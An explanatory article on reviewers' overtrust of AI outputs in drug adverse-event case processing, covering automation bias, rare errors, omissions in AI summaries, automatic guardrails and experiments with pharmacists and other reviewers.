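# Overtrust in AI-assisted adverse event review and how to monitor it

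## What do adverse event reviewers do, and where does AI enter their work?

Pharmacovigilance is the work of collecting and assessing reports of harmful effects of medicines, and preventing those effects. Its basic document is the individual case safety report (ICSR, or "case"), which records one patient's suspected side effect. Patients, nurses, doctors and pharmacists send these reports to the company that sells the drug or directly to a regulator. The company must assess the reports it receives and pass on those the rules require. The drug in a report may have had nothing to do with the event. Safety staff learn mainly from looking at many reports together, to find drugs and events that appear together more often than expected.

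When FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, launched a new database in March 2026, it put its past workload at about 6 million adverse event reports a year, counting devices, foods and animal products along with drugs and vaccines. Companies and regulators have turned to AI systems that sort reports, extract facts, suggest codes and draft summaries, and they rely on human reviewers to catch the mistakes. A reviewer here is anyone whose job includes confirming or changing an AI output, from the person who logs an email to the physician who assesses the case medically. This check can fail through overtrust, which means relying on an AI output more than its reliability on that case warrants. Overtrust shows when a reviewer accepts outputs that are wrong.

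Much of the vocabulary here comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva body whose working groups have written drug-safety guidance since the 1980s. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, published at the end of 2025, is the consensus report of its Working Group XIV, which brought together regulators, companies and academics in 2022. The report is not binding, and it sets out principles instead of technical instructions because the group expected more specific guidance to go out of date quickly.

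### One report, from arrival to submission

In a hypothetical case, a nurse emails a company to report that a 67-year-old woman fainted two days after starting its blood-pressure tablet, was admitted to hospital overnight, and recovered once her doctor stopped the drug.

Intake staff first decide whether the email is a valid case. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), both at FDA, list the four minimum elements in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. The company must prepare a case if all four are present, as they are in the nurse's email. An AI tool at this step answers yes or no, perhaps with the relevant phrases highlighted, and the reviewer checks that the answer is right. A wrong "no" is the more serious error, because nobody looks again at a message filed as "not a case" unless someone samples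 the rejected messages.

The next step is data entry. Someone copies the age, the dates, the dose, the other medicines and the outcome from the email into the fields of a safety database. When a language model fills in the fields, the reviewer compares them with the source. CIOMS describes a trial at an unnamed drug company, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract the data and had people check every field. Four experienced professionals processed documents either by hand or with the fields already filled. The company estimated that using the model saved 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes a case. On average, the model extracted 69.4 data points per case, and the staff corrected 2.4 of them.

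That ratio is impressive, but the same trial also scored the model's output field by field, and scores on cases from patient support programmes ranged from 60% to 100%. Some fields were therefore much less reliable than the average suggests. The 2.4 figure also includes only errors that people noticed and fixed, so there may have been more.

Some fields are much harder to extract than others. In older company work that Ball and Dal Pan collected, F1 scores ranged from 0.91 for the reporter's occupation to 0.36 for the sentence that describes the adverse event. The F1 score combines precision P (the share of the tool's finds that are right) with recall R (the share of the true items it finds), as 2PR/(P + R), so 1 is perfect. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also from FDA, compared two models on roughly 800 annotated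 FDA reports. A small model trained on the task scored 0.54, and Llama-4, a general model given only a prompt, scored 0.42. The scoring was strict about where each phrase begins and ends, and Llama-4 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. The scores do show that the event itself, which matters most, can be harder to extract than the details around it.

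Many reports also need translating. Another company in the CIOMS report built an AI translation assistant that cut translation effort by about 30% in Portuguese, the first language the company tried. A human translator checks every output, and the edited texts are then used to train the model. If the translator does not correct a mistranslation, the model can be trained on it as an approved example.

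Suppose now that the woman's doctor reports the same faint. The database holds two cases where there was one patient, and an opinion piece in The Scientist warns that duplicates of this kind can inflate the statistics that analysts use to spot safety signals. Duplicate-detection software scores pairs of reports for similarity, and the reviewer confirms or rejects the match. An early version of one regulator's tool found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports but only 13% in a set of reports on biological medicines, according to CIOMS. Nearly everything it flagged was a true duplicate. A reviewer who looked only at the flagged pairs would have come away with a very good opinion of the tool and seen nothing of the other 87%. (The developers have since improved it a good deal.)

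The event then needs a standard name. Safety databases use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) so that "fainted", "passed out" and "blacked out" can be counted together. The dictionary's term for the woman's event is "syncope". An AI tool suggests a code, and the reviewer accepts it or picks another. Wu and colleagues cite 87% to 90% accuracy for ALIGN, a coding system built on language models. At that accuracy, the reviewer should reject about one in every eight to ten suggestions. A wrong suggestion can also be nearly right. Many accounts of a faint could plausibly be coded as "dizziness", but the case would then be counted with the wrong events.

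The reviewer then judges seriousness and expectedness, which determine how the case must be reported to the regulator. A case is serious if it meets a regulatory criterion such as death, danger to life or hospital admission. Seriousness differs from severity, which is how intense the event was. A severe headache may be non-serious, while our patient's faint is serious because the hospital admitted her. An event is expected if the drug's official product information already lists it. For both judgments, an AI tool produces a label, and the reviewer confirms it against the account of what happened and the product information. In the work that Ball and Dal Pan reviewed, an industry classifier for seriousness had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.79, again with technology that predates current language models.

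Causality assessment, the judgment of how likely it is that the drug caused the event, is the least mechanical step. The assessor weighs the timing, what happened when the patient stopped the drug, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and what is known about how the drug works. This use of expert judgment is called "global introspection". An AI tool may offer a category or a score for the reviewer to endorse. Wu and colleagues regard this step as the least ready for automation. In their pilot, a language model too readily classified cases as fit for a causality judgment when human reviewers thought the evidence too thin, though a pilot on a single series of cases is slight evidence. They also report that human adjudicators fully agree on a yes-or-no causality classification in only about 61% of cases, so it is often unclear what would count as a wrong AI output at this step.

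Each case also carries a narrative, the free-text account of what happened to the patient. A language model can draft the narrative or summarize a long one. The reviewer then confirms that the text is faithful to the source, which is harder than it looks because the text doesn't show what was left out. To notice that a summary has dropped the woman's second blood-pressure drug, the reviewer has to go back to the nurse's email. Wu and colleagues point out that a summary can read smoothly and still omit important clinical details or overstate the case against the drug.

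A quality check follows, staff write to the reporter for anything missing, and the company sends the case to the regulator in a standard electronic format. The deadline depends on the earlier labels. As the rules stood in 2025, the US regulation (21 CFR 314.80) gave a company 15 calendar days to report a case that was both serious and unexpected. The EU's Directive 2001/83/EC gave 15 days for any serious case and 90 days for a non-serious one from within the EU. If an AI tool marks the woman's fainting as "non-serious" and the reviewer agrees, an EU company believes it has 90 days when it has 15.

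### What is running in 2026

According to FDA, its new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) went live on March 11, 2026, and took over the data of the older FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, the main US collection of drug reports. The launch changed how the agency stores and publishes reports. It did not change what companies must submit, at least for medical devices, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing on device reports by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

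It is less clear how much of AEMS uses AI. FDA mentions "AI-based redaction and digitization tools" in its description of the system. The software vendor ThinkTrends announced that its AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own) take in emailed forms, scanned documents and handwritten reports for AEMS, then extract, classify and code the contents. *ThinkTrends' Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA* (Deswal, 2026) covered this in the trade press on April 28, 2026. If the vendor's account is right, the agents handle several of the steps that the nurse's email went through. ThinkTrends published no error rate with the announcement and did not say who checks the output.

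(Anyone who looks for later news on the agency's website should know that it has changed its terms. Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.)

In a smaller but better documented example, safety officers at Bayer's French subsidiary use the company's internal language model, MyGenAssist, to draft letters asking reporters for information missing from a case. The officer reviews each draft and changes it if needed. Benaïche's *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* timed three members of staff in early 2024, for nine weeks without the tool and nine weeks with it. After adjusting for the type of recipient, the number of questions and the member of staff, the study found that the time per case was 23.3% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 13.8% to 32.8%). Reporters answered about as often as before.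 The study measured time and replies, so it does not show whether the officers were catching the model's errors or had simply begun to read faster.

Little else has been published about how AI is used in this work. CIOMS lists a few systems in routine use, including automated coding of medicine names in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, and automated sorting of incoming reports at the Swedish regulator. It notes that drug companies' deployments may rely largely on vendor software that nobody has described publicly.

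### In the loop and on the loop

These systems give people different roles, which affects what overtrust looks like. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person can intervene in every decision the AI system makes. Bayer's letters work this way, and so did the GPT-4 trial, where staff checked all the extracted data. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI system decides and a person monitors its operation, usually by checking samples.

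The duplicate-detection tool shows why organisations end up with the second. Its current version has screened more than 30 million old reports and handles about 8,000 new ones a day. According to CIOMS, people cannot review all of that output, though medical reviewers can inspect a group of duplicates when studying a series of cases. When CIOMS wrote, the regulator did not yet have a solid quality-assurance plan for the tool, but it intended to run periodic audits.

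With a person in the loop, overtrust occurs in individual cases, when the reviewer accepts a wrong label. With a person on the loop, the organisation may trust the system too much even if the reviewer checks every sampled case carefully, because it samples too few cases or picks the easy ones. No one reviews the errors outside the sample. CIOMS places the two arrangements on a range and describes one in between, where the system passes the cases it handles poorly to a specialist, which works only if the system can identify those cases.

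CIOMS notes that human review alone does not guarantee accurate output. Ball and Dal Pan say the human and the AI together should perform at least as well as the humans did before, which seems the right test. Measuring the model's accuracy and the reviewer's skill separately cannot show whether a system passes it.

### Overtrust and its opposite

In the fainting case, the reviewer overtrusts the AI system by clicking "accept" on its "non-serious" label, even though the last line of the nurse's email mentions the hospital admission. Overtrust describes what the reviewer did with this output on this case. It doesn't require any particular feelings about AI, so even a tired reviewer who dislikes the software can overtrust it.

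Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It is one explanation of the click, since the reviewer may have seen the label and stopped looking for reasons to disagree. The CIOMS glossary puts automation bias under one heading with "automation complacency", in which people monitor the output too little, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. A wrong acceptance does not by itself show automation bias, because it can have other causes. For example, the reviewer may have read the last line but not known that an overnight admission counts.

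The opposite mistake is undue rejection of AI outputs. Suppose the system had labelled the case "serious" and the reviewer, who thinks of fainting as minor, had changed the label. Changing or rejecting an AI output is called an override, and this one replaced a right answer with a wrong one. To avoid this, CIOMS tells reviewers to beware of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and to stay open to AI outputs that are unexpected but correct. Needless suspicion also wastes time, even when the reviewer eventually reaches the right answer, and the tool was usually bought to save time.

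The aim between these faults is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. It does not set a target acceptance rate. In the GPT-4 trial, if the 2.4 corrections per case were all the errors, a person who accepted every field without reading it would have been right on about 67 of every 69 fields.

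## Why do reviewers accept AI output without checking it?

The following case is invented. On March 3 a US pharmacist reports to a company that a 58-year-old man became confused four days after starting its new migraine tablet. He stopped the tablet and recovered the same day. The product information does not list confusion, so the event is unexpected, but nothing in the report makes it serious. The AI system correctly labels the case "non-serious", and a reviewer confirms the label.

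On March 14 the man's doctor returns a three-page follow-up form. Nearly all of it answers the company's questions about dose, batch number and other medicines, but in one line on the last page the doctor mentions that the hospital kept the man on a ward for two nights. A language model condenses the form into two sentences for the narrative and drops that line. The model that assigns the seriousness label works from the narrative, not the form, so it produces "non-serious" again, which this time is wrong.

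A reviewer reopens a case late in the day, with forty others waiting, and accepts the tool's label without opening the form. The narrative, the selected label and the accept button are already on her screen, while the form is an attachment that takes a separate click and a few minutes to read. She accepted the same label on this case eleven days ago and can't remember when the tool last got one wrong. The narrative seems to support the label, but the label came from the narrative, and both depend on the same missing line. To change the label, she would have to choose a seriousness criterion, type a reason and send the case to a physician.

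After that, nobody has much reason to look again. The case goes into the slower queue for non-serious cases. A physician reads the narrative a week later, sees that a colleague has confirmed the label, and concentrates on the medical content. The quality team checks a sample of the month's cases that doesn't include this one. The company never sends the expedited report, which was due within 15 days.

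At each step, accepting the label was a little easier than questioning it. Researchers have studied most of these pressures, but rarely in drug safety. Many of their experiments tested students or paid online participants on quite different tasks.

### A good record

The reviewer's trust is understandable. If a tool gets 98% of its labels right, checking them usually feels like wasted effort. But a long run of right labels is weaker evidence than it seems. A tool that gets 2% of labels wrong still has a 36% chance of producing 50 right ones in a row (0.98^50, if errors are independent). The reviewer also remembers the run as more accurate than it was, because wrong labels that she accepted without checking look right to her. And the overall record may consist mostly of simple cases, which are poor evidence of how the tool handles news that arrives late in an attachment, as it does on March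 14.

Some experimental evidence suggests that good experiences with AI lead to overtrust. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann, in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. After a round in which every AI prediction was right and they received feedback on their own performance, participants relied more on the predictions and made more errors when the predictions were wrong.

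A larger experiment found no such effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as "according to the AI" but had written them themselves to control where the mistakes fell. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how the workers handled the next seven.

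Three figures are a very short run, so this result is weak evidence about a reviewer who has seen thousands of labels, but it does count against the idea that first impressions determine whether people accept AI output. Participants' existing attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on those attitudes a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct figures.

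### The answer already on the screen

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first doesn't have to look for her own, as she would with a blank field. She may then stay too close to that answer, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggested labels in a deliberately ambiguous labelling task. The study leaves open whether specialists would do the same, which is the more useful question for drug safety.

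Ready-made scores had a more mixed effect in an online hiring experiment with 260 people. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave some participants racially biased scores for job applicants and let them edit the numbers. About 60% of them did not notice the bias, even when asked about it directly. Yet as a group they changed more scores than participants who received unbiased ones. Apparently some corrected individual scores that looked odd without seeing the overall pattern.

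Reviewers may also accept an answer because changing it takes work. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have discouraged rejections whether or not they were warranted. In drug safety, that would do more harm than good if missing a serious case is far worse than making an unnecessary change.

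Finding out whether a label needs changing usually takes more effort than changing it. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example needs four minutes to read the attachments to each case. Her queue of forty cases would take two hours and forty minutes. If one label in fifty is wrong, she will spend an average of 200 minutes reading for every error she finds, even if she never misses one. Accepting the labels unchecked seems to her a sensible use of time, partly because she doesn't see the people who might be harmed by a missed safety signal.

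Saving effort does not explain all of this. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy, and it made no real difference, though the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the top tenth. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a confused digit, but only 31% of the errors they had to apply the task's definitions to recognise. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, so many of them probably looked at the wrong figure and didn't see a problem. A reviewer who doesn't know that two nights on a ward make a case serious would miss an error in the same way.

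### Deadlines and colleagues

Time pressure makes these shortcuts more attractive. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people anchored more strongly on AI suggestions when they had less time to decide. *A Conceptual Framework for Applying Ethical Principles of AI to Medical Practice* suggests, without measuring the effect, that heavy mental workload may explain why physicians sometimes follow automated decisions uncritically. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment that varies the length of safety reviewers' queues and counts the wrong labels they accept.

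Reporting deadlines could make the problem worse by reducing scrutiny of cases that the AI wrongly labels "non-serious." A company has good reason to review cases with a 15-day deadline first, and the label determines which cases those are. If a case is wrongly labeled "serious," several people soon look at it, and any of them may correct the label. A case wrongly labeled "non-serious" goes to the back of the queue, where reviewers have less reason to hurry or look closely, even though this is the error that most needs a second look.

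The reviewer in the invented case also knew that a physician would see it after her, the physician knew that the reviewer had already confirmed the label, and both knew that the company had a quality team. Each could reasonably expect somebody else to catch a mistake. The tool gives them one more safeguard to rely on, particularly since the company chose and approved it. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* lists institutional endorsement among the conditions that encourage over-reliance, together with time pressure and an impression of technical sophistication. It describes clinicians who remain legally liable while relying more and more on the machine's output in their reasoning.

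Other writers on medicine make a similar complaint. *Beyond Automation* warns that a clinician can turn from an independent evaluator into a "procedural confirmer" of machine output. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, about software that drafts consultation notes, argues that formal responsibility does not ensure effective oversight, since clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully produce. These are arguments rather than experiments, but they fit the invented case well, since the reviewer's name is on the label even though she contributed only a click.

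Adding people helps less if they all see the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between annotators may overstate the quality of their work when the same machine-made labels influenced them all. In the invented case, the physician's silence about the label adds almost no evidence that it is right beyond the reviewer's click, because both had read the narrative with the missing line.

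### Following the machine and missing what it left out

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to Mosier and colleagues, whose definition of the bias Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach quote. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong output, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it.

The reviewer in the invented case made both kinds of error. She confirmed a wrong label, an error of commission. She also missed the hospital stay because nothing on her screen pointed to it, an error of omission. The design of the screen partly determines which error a person makes. If the tool had displayed an alert for serious cases and nothing for the rest, she would have had no wrong label to follow, and the same oversight would have been only an error of omission.

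A company can usually find an error of commission later by comparing the confirmed label with the doctor's form. An error of omission may leave no record, such as when duplicate-detection software fails to flag a pair of reports and the log contains no reviewer decision to examine. A company that studies only its reviewers' decisions on AI outputs will therefore mainly find errors of commission.

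(The terms can confuse, because medical papers often apply them to the machine. There, an AI-written summary commits an "error of omission" when it leaves a fact out. Below, "omission" on its own means a fact missing from a text, and "error of omission" means the reviewer's failure to notice a problem.)

Different tools can expose a reviewer to different mixtures of these errors. In Wu and colleagues' extraction pilot, BioBERT, a small model trained on the task, did better than Llama-4 on the FDA reports. The gap was wider on reports about vaccines, where BioBERT had an F1 score of 0.53 and Llama-4 had 0.31. Llama-4 tended to invent positions for phrases in the text, misplace their boundaries and confuse categories. BioBERT was more conservative and marked fewer things that weren't there. A reviewer using Llama-4 would have had plenty of wrong output to reject. With a conservative tool, the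 greater danger may be the passages it leaves unmarked, because nothing prompts the reviewer to read them.

The FDA researchers offer this comparison only as an illustration. At scores this low, reviewers would see mistakes so often that few would keep trusting the tool for long. A tool that is nearly always right poses a different problem, because reviewers would rarely see it make a mistake.

### When errors become rare

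People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. CIOMS applies this to drug safety, warning that high-performing AI systems may need their own monitoring strategies because people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. The study it cites is a 2008 paper on visual search, not case processing.

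Signal detection theory offers one account of what happens. It separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart (their sensitivity) from how readily they give one answer instead of the other (their criterion). In face matching, let H be the share of matching pairs that a person calls a match, and F the share of mismatched pairs that the person wrongly calls a match. Then:

- sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F)
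- the criterion is C = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who comes to expect matches may see the faces as clearly as before, so that d′ stays the same, but C falls, meaning that they say "match" more readily to both true matches and mismatches. A reviewer who expects every label to be right may start to accept labels more readily in the same way.

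Kokje and colleagues tested how rare mismatches affect people who compare faces with the help of an AI prediction. Their analysis included 78 people in Germany, recruited online. Each person judged three blocks of 40 pairs of faces. Mismatches made up 50% of one block (20 pairs), 10% of another (4 pairs) and 5% of the third (2 pairs). The AI prediction was wrong on three pairs in every block. The researchers did not tell participants how common mismatches were or how accurate the AI was.

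The rate of mismatches had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Participants did worse on mismatches than on matches across the experiment, but there was no clear evidence that rarity widened this gap. The gap looked wider at a 10% mismatch rate, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), but at 5% the estimate pointed the other way and was very imprecise. Participants did shift their criterion considerably towards answering "match" in both blocks where mismatches were rare.

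Overall accuracy is a weak test of the low-prevalence effect, though. In the 5% block, a person who pressed "match" every time would have been right on 38 of 40 pairs but missed every mismatch. There were also very few of the cases that matter most, since each of the two blocks with rare mismatches contained only one mismatched pair that the AI wrongly called a match. The results therefore depended heavily on how alike the two faces in that pair were.

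The experiment varied how often mismatches occurred but kept the number of AI errors fixed. In drug safety, this would be like changing the share of serious cases in the queue while keeping the quality of the tool the same. So the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers catch a smaller share of a tool's mistakes when the tool is better.

Research on face matching without AI also has mixed results. Of the studies that Kokje and colleagues review, two found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare, while Papesh and Goldinger found that people became significantly worse at detecting them. Unlike the other two studies, theirs told participants whether each decision was right. People may learn from this feedback that "match" is nearly always correct.

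Even if the effect does carry over to case review, a better model will not necessarily lead to worse results. Let e be the share of AI labels that are wrong, and f the false acceptance rate, which is the share of those wrong labels that the reviewer accepts. Ignoring correct labels that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, the share of cases that end up wrong is e × f. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and the reviewer accepts 20% of them, so 2 cases in 100 end up wrong. If a new model halves the error rate to 5% but the false acceptance rate doubles to 40%, 2 cases in 100 still end up wrong. If the false acceptance rate rises above 40%, more cases end up wrong than before. But if the new model gets only 2% of labels wrong, the results will be no worse than before even if the reviewer accepts every label.

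So a very good model could well be harder to supervise without being less safe. The arithmetic also treats all errors alike, which is a mistake in drug safety. The few errors that remain may include the least obvious ones, such as missing a hospital stay recorded on the last page of a form, and a model can do very well on average while still making them.

Companies may also check less as a tool improves. CIOMS describes a cautious launch with a high share of human review, after which companies gradually reduce the frequency, number or depth of checks as their confidence in the system grows. That confidence should come from agreed indicators and from experts who examine samples of output. The plan is reasonable, but the experts may be subject to the low-prevalence effect too. If they overlook rare errors in the samples, the tool will look better than it is, and the company will relax its checks.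 Reviewers who seldom correct anything may also lose practice.

### Why a summary is harder to check than a label

A label is a single claim, and the reviewer knows what would refute it, but some labels take more work to check than others. To confirm "serious", she needs to find only one sentence in the source that meets one criterion for seriousness. To confirm "non-serious", she has to read the whole source to make sure it contains no such sentence. The label in the invented case was the kind that requires reading the whole source.

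A summary can contain invented statements or omit facts it should include. To find inventions, the reviewer has to check each statement in the summary against the source. To find omissions, she has to go through the source and decide whether each fact belongs in the summary. Doing both properly means reading the whole source closely, so the summary saves her little reading.

The second direction is easy to skip because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains, missing information leaves nothing in the output to inspect. A reviewer could check both of the language model's sentences against the doctor's form, word by word, and find no errors, even if the model had left something out.

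Omissions also seem to be common, judging by studies of medical records. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software suggested facts that might be missing from AI-written summaries of 25 hospital admissions, and two clinicians judged the suggestions without knowing which system had made them. The summaries averaged 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each, counting any that at least one clinician confirmed. A stricter rule would give a lower figure. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries of patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, but when physicians found inaccuracies, they mentioned missing information more often than invented information.

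*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of software that writes up consultations, found that the details most often left out included normal findings and symptoms that patients had reported. A family doctor may be able to manage without some of these, but in a drug-safety case the patient's symptoms may be the adverse event itself, and a normal test result may rule out another cause.

Wu and colleagues extend the concern beyond single cases, warning that information lost from summaries could distort the interpretation of a safety signal. If summaries regularly drop the same kind of detail, an analyst who reads fifty of them is no more likely to notice than one who reads a single summary.

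There is only weak evidence that reviewers catch inventions but miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published figures on how well people detect gaps in clinical text. In one study it cites, by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions and objective errors at similar rates, only about a quarter to a third of each. In another, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but access to the source does not solve the problem, because reviewers still have to read it and recognise what matters.

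Physicians may miss so many visible errors because language models write fluently, with few of the clumsy sentences that make a reader stop. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people put less effort into thinking of an alternative when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, which makes them more likely to accept it uncritically. *Confident but unsupported*, on using language models to assess liver injury from drugs, warns that fluent answers can appear decisive even when the evidence behind them is weak. One of the ten physicians' summaries described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" where the record had "moderate", an error that is hard to notice because either word fits the sentence.

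Invented content in AI-written notes may be rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to apply. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions significant enough to affect a patient's care. At that invention rate, a reviewer would read about 68 sentences for each invented one.

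In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. The case for checking AI summaries depends on whether the person who signs them off can find the errors, not on whether AI summaries are worse than clinicians' own.

### Letting software compare the text with its source

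People are poor at this comparison, so one response is to automate parts of it. Hakim, Painter and colleagues, from the drug company GSK and several universities, did this for drug safety in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). They trained a language model on about 131,000 of GSK's case reports to turn Japanese reports into English narratives. They then built "guardrails", automatic checks that block or flag suspect text before anyone relies on it.

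The unguarded output shows how far readability and accuracy can come apart. Drug-safety experts assessed 210 of the English narratives. They rated 62% as completely or mostly clear, but judged only 35% clinically accurate. About 60% contained a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information, and around two-thirds or more had an adverse event or outcome that was wrong or missing. The model was small and is now old, so current systems should do much better. (The human translations weren't faultless either. Bilingual reviewers found that only 60% of the contractor's existing English versions captured the meaning of the original well enough.)

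The strictest guardrail searches the Japanese source and the English narrative for every name in a drug dictionary, treats brand and generic names of the same drug as matches, and stops the case if a name appears in only one of the texts. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the model had made up. The sample was small, and the check could miss misspelled names. But it can detect omitted drugs as well as invented ones, and it checks every case the same way, no matter how many it has already processed.

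Hakim and colleagues give another reason to stop such errors before a person sees them. A reviewer who corrects an invented fact may still remember it later as true, and a human check at the end of the process cannot prevent that.

The method depends on a list of things to look for. It worked less well for adverse events, partly because people describe them in ordinary words. It left many events unmatched even when it compared the source with the contractor's translation. It would not have helped in the invented case, since a hospital stay is neither a drug nor an adverse event. A similar rule could search every attachment for words about hospital admission and compare the result with the seriousness label. That rule would probably have caught the doctor's line, but it would also have raised many false alarms over hospital pharmacists and addresses.

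For errors that no dictionary covers, the team tried highlighting the words about which the model was most uncertain, so that reviewers could focus on those passages. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and a wide spread of probabilities indicates uncertainty. But when the researchers averaged this measure over whole cases, the clinically accurate narratives tended to have higher uncertainty than the inaccurate ones. They suggest that the model may have been more confident on the cases it was more likely to get wrong. They still think the measure could be useful, but a reviewer who took a lack of highlighting as a sign of safety would have tended to check the accurate narratives and skip the inaccurate ones.

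## How often do trained professionals follow wrong AI advice?

Nobody seems to have measured how often drug safety reviewers follow wrong AI advice. In experiments in other health professions, participants followed anywhere from about one in seven wrong recommendations to as many as four in five, but the tasks differed too much for an average to be meaningful.

CIOMS acknowledges "limited experience" of testing people and AI systems together in pharmacovigilance, although this is the relevant test wherever AI supports a human decision. It also explains why such tests are hard to run. Reviewers differ in skill and preferences. Experts already know the famous safety signals, so researchers cannot hide the answers from them. And if the person and the AI together are supposed to beat unaided experts, it is unclear who should decide the correct answers. The last two problems apply mostly to signal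 detection and difficult judgments. They matter much less for a seriousness label, where the test is whether the reviewer noticed a fact such as a two-night hospital stay.

CIOMS cites AstraZeneca as an example of judging a whole process against a manual one. In *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance*, Park, Djelassi and colleagues (2024) tested a model that sorts published articles by whether the company's safety teams need to read them. They ran it alongside the human teams and mainly compared recall, since the biggest risk was missing a safety signal. The model's recall was comparable to the teams', and AstraZeneca accepted it only for products where the company had rigorously shown that the model did no worse than people. This is a careful way to decide whether to replace a manual step, but it does not show what people do when they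 receive a wrong answer from the model, because the model and the teams worked in parallel.

Bayer's study of AI-drafted letters deliberately left this question out. Benaïche explains that the team did not study the model's reliability because the tool was only a drafting aid. That reasoning is circular, because the model's errors are harmless only if the officers catch them.

A brief search found no later experiment with safety reviewers, though one may exist. The closest match is an undated project page, *Optimizing Human-AI Collaboration*, which describes planned single-blind field experiments with safety experts at a large European drug company. The researchers also intend to compare the experts' past decisions with later changes to FDA-approved labels. They mark the project as work in progress and give no results.

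### Pharmacists checking pills

The closest experiment comes from pharmacy, where pharmacists check that the tablets in a vial match the prescription before the vial goes to a patient. This resembles confirming a database field against a source document because both tasks are repetitive, most items are correct, and each check has a definite right answer.

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 licensed US pharmacists check filled vials on a computer by comparing a photograph of each vial with a reference image. Each pharmacist made 100 checks alone and 100 with AI advice. Half the pharmacists received "black-box" advice, which showed only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the model's confidence.

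With AI advice, 76 of the 100 vials held the right pill and 24 the wrong one. The AI wrongly advised rejecting 16 of the right pills and wrongly advised accepting 2 of the wrong ones. (The paper puts the AI's accuracy at 79%, but that is how often it identified the pill. In three trials it misidentified a wrong pill and still correctly advised rejecting it, so the advice was right 82 times in 100.) The pharmacists made the correct decision this often:

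| Pill in the vial and AI advice | No AI | Black-box AI | AI with confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rightly advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI wrongly advises accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI rightly advises accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI wrongly advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row covers the cases that could hurt a patient, where the model advised accepting a wrong pill. Lester and colleagues conclude from it that showing the model's uncertainty safeguards against such advice, but the sample is too small to support that. Each group had 15 pharmacists, who each saw only two such vials, so the percentages represent 23 correct decisions out of 30 in the black-box group and 25 out of 30 in the group shown the uncertainty. The black-box group's 7 wrong acceptances are compatible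 with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%, and that range doesn't account for the use of only two photographs.

It isn't clear that the bad advice did harm here. Pharmacists working without AI accepted 18.8% of the wrong pills, a rate between those of the two AI groups, but the unaided checks used a different set of images, which may have been easier or harder.

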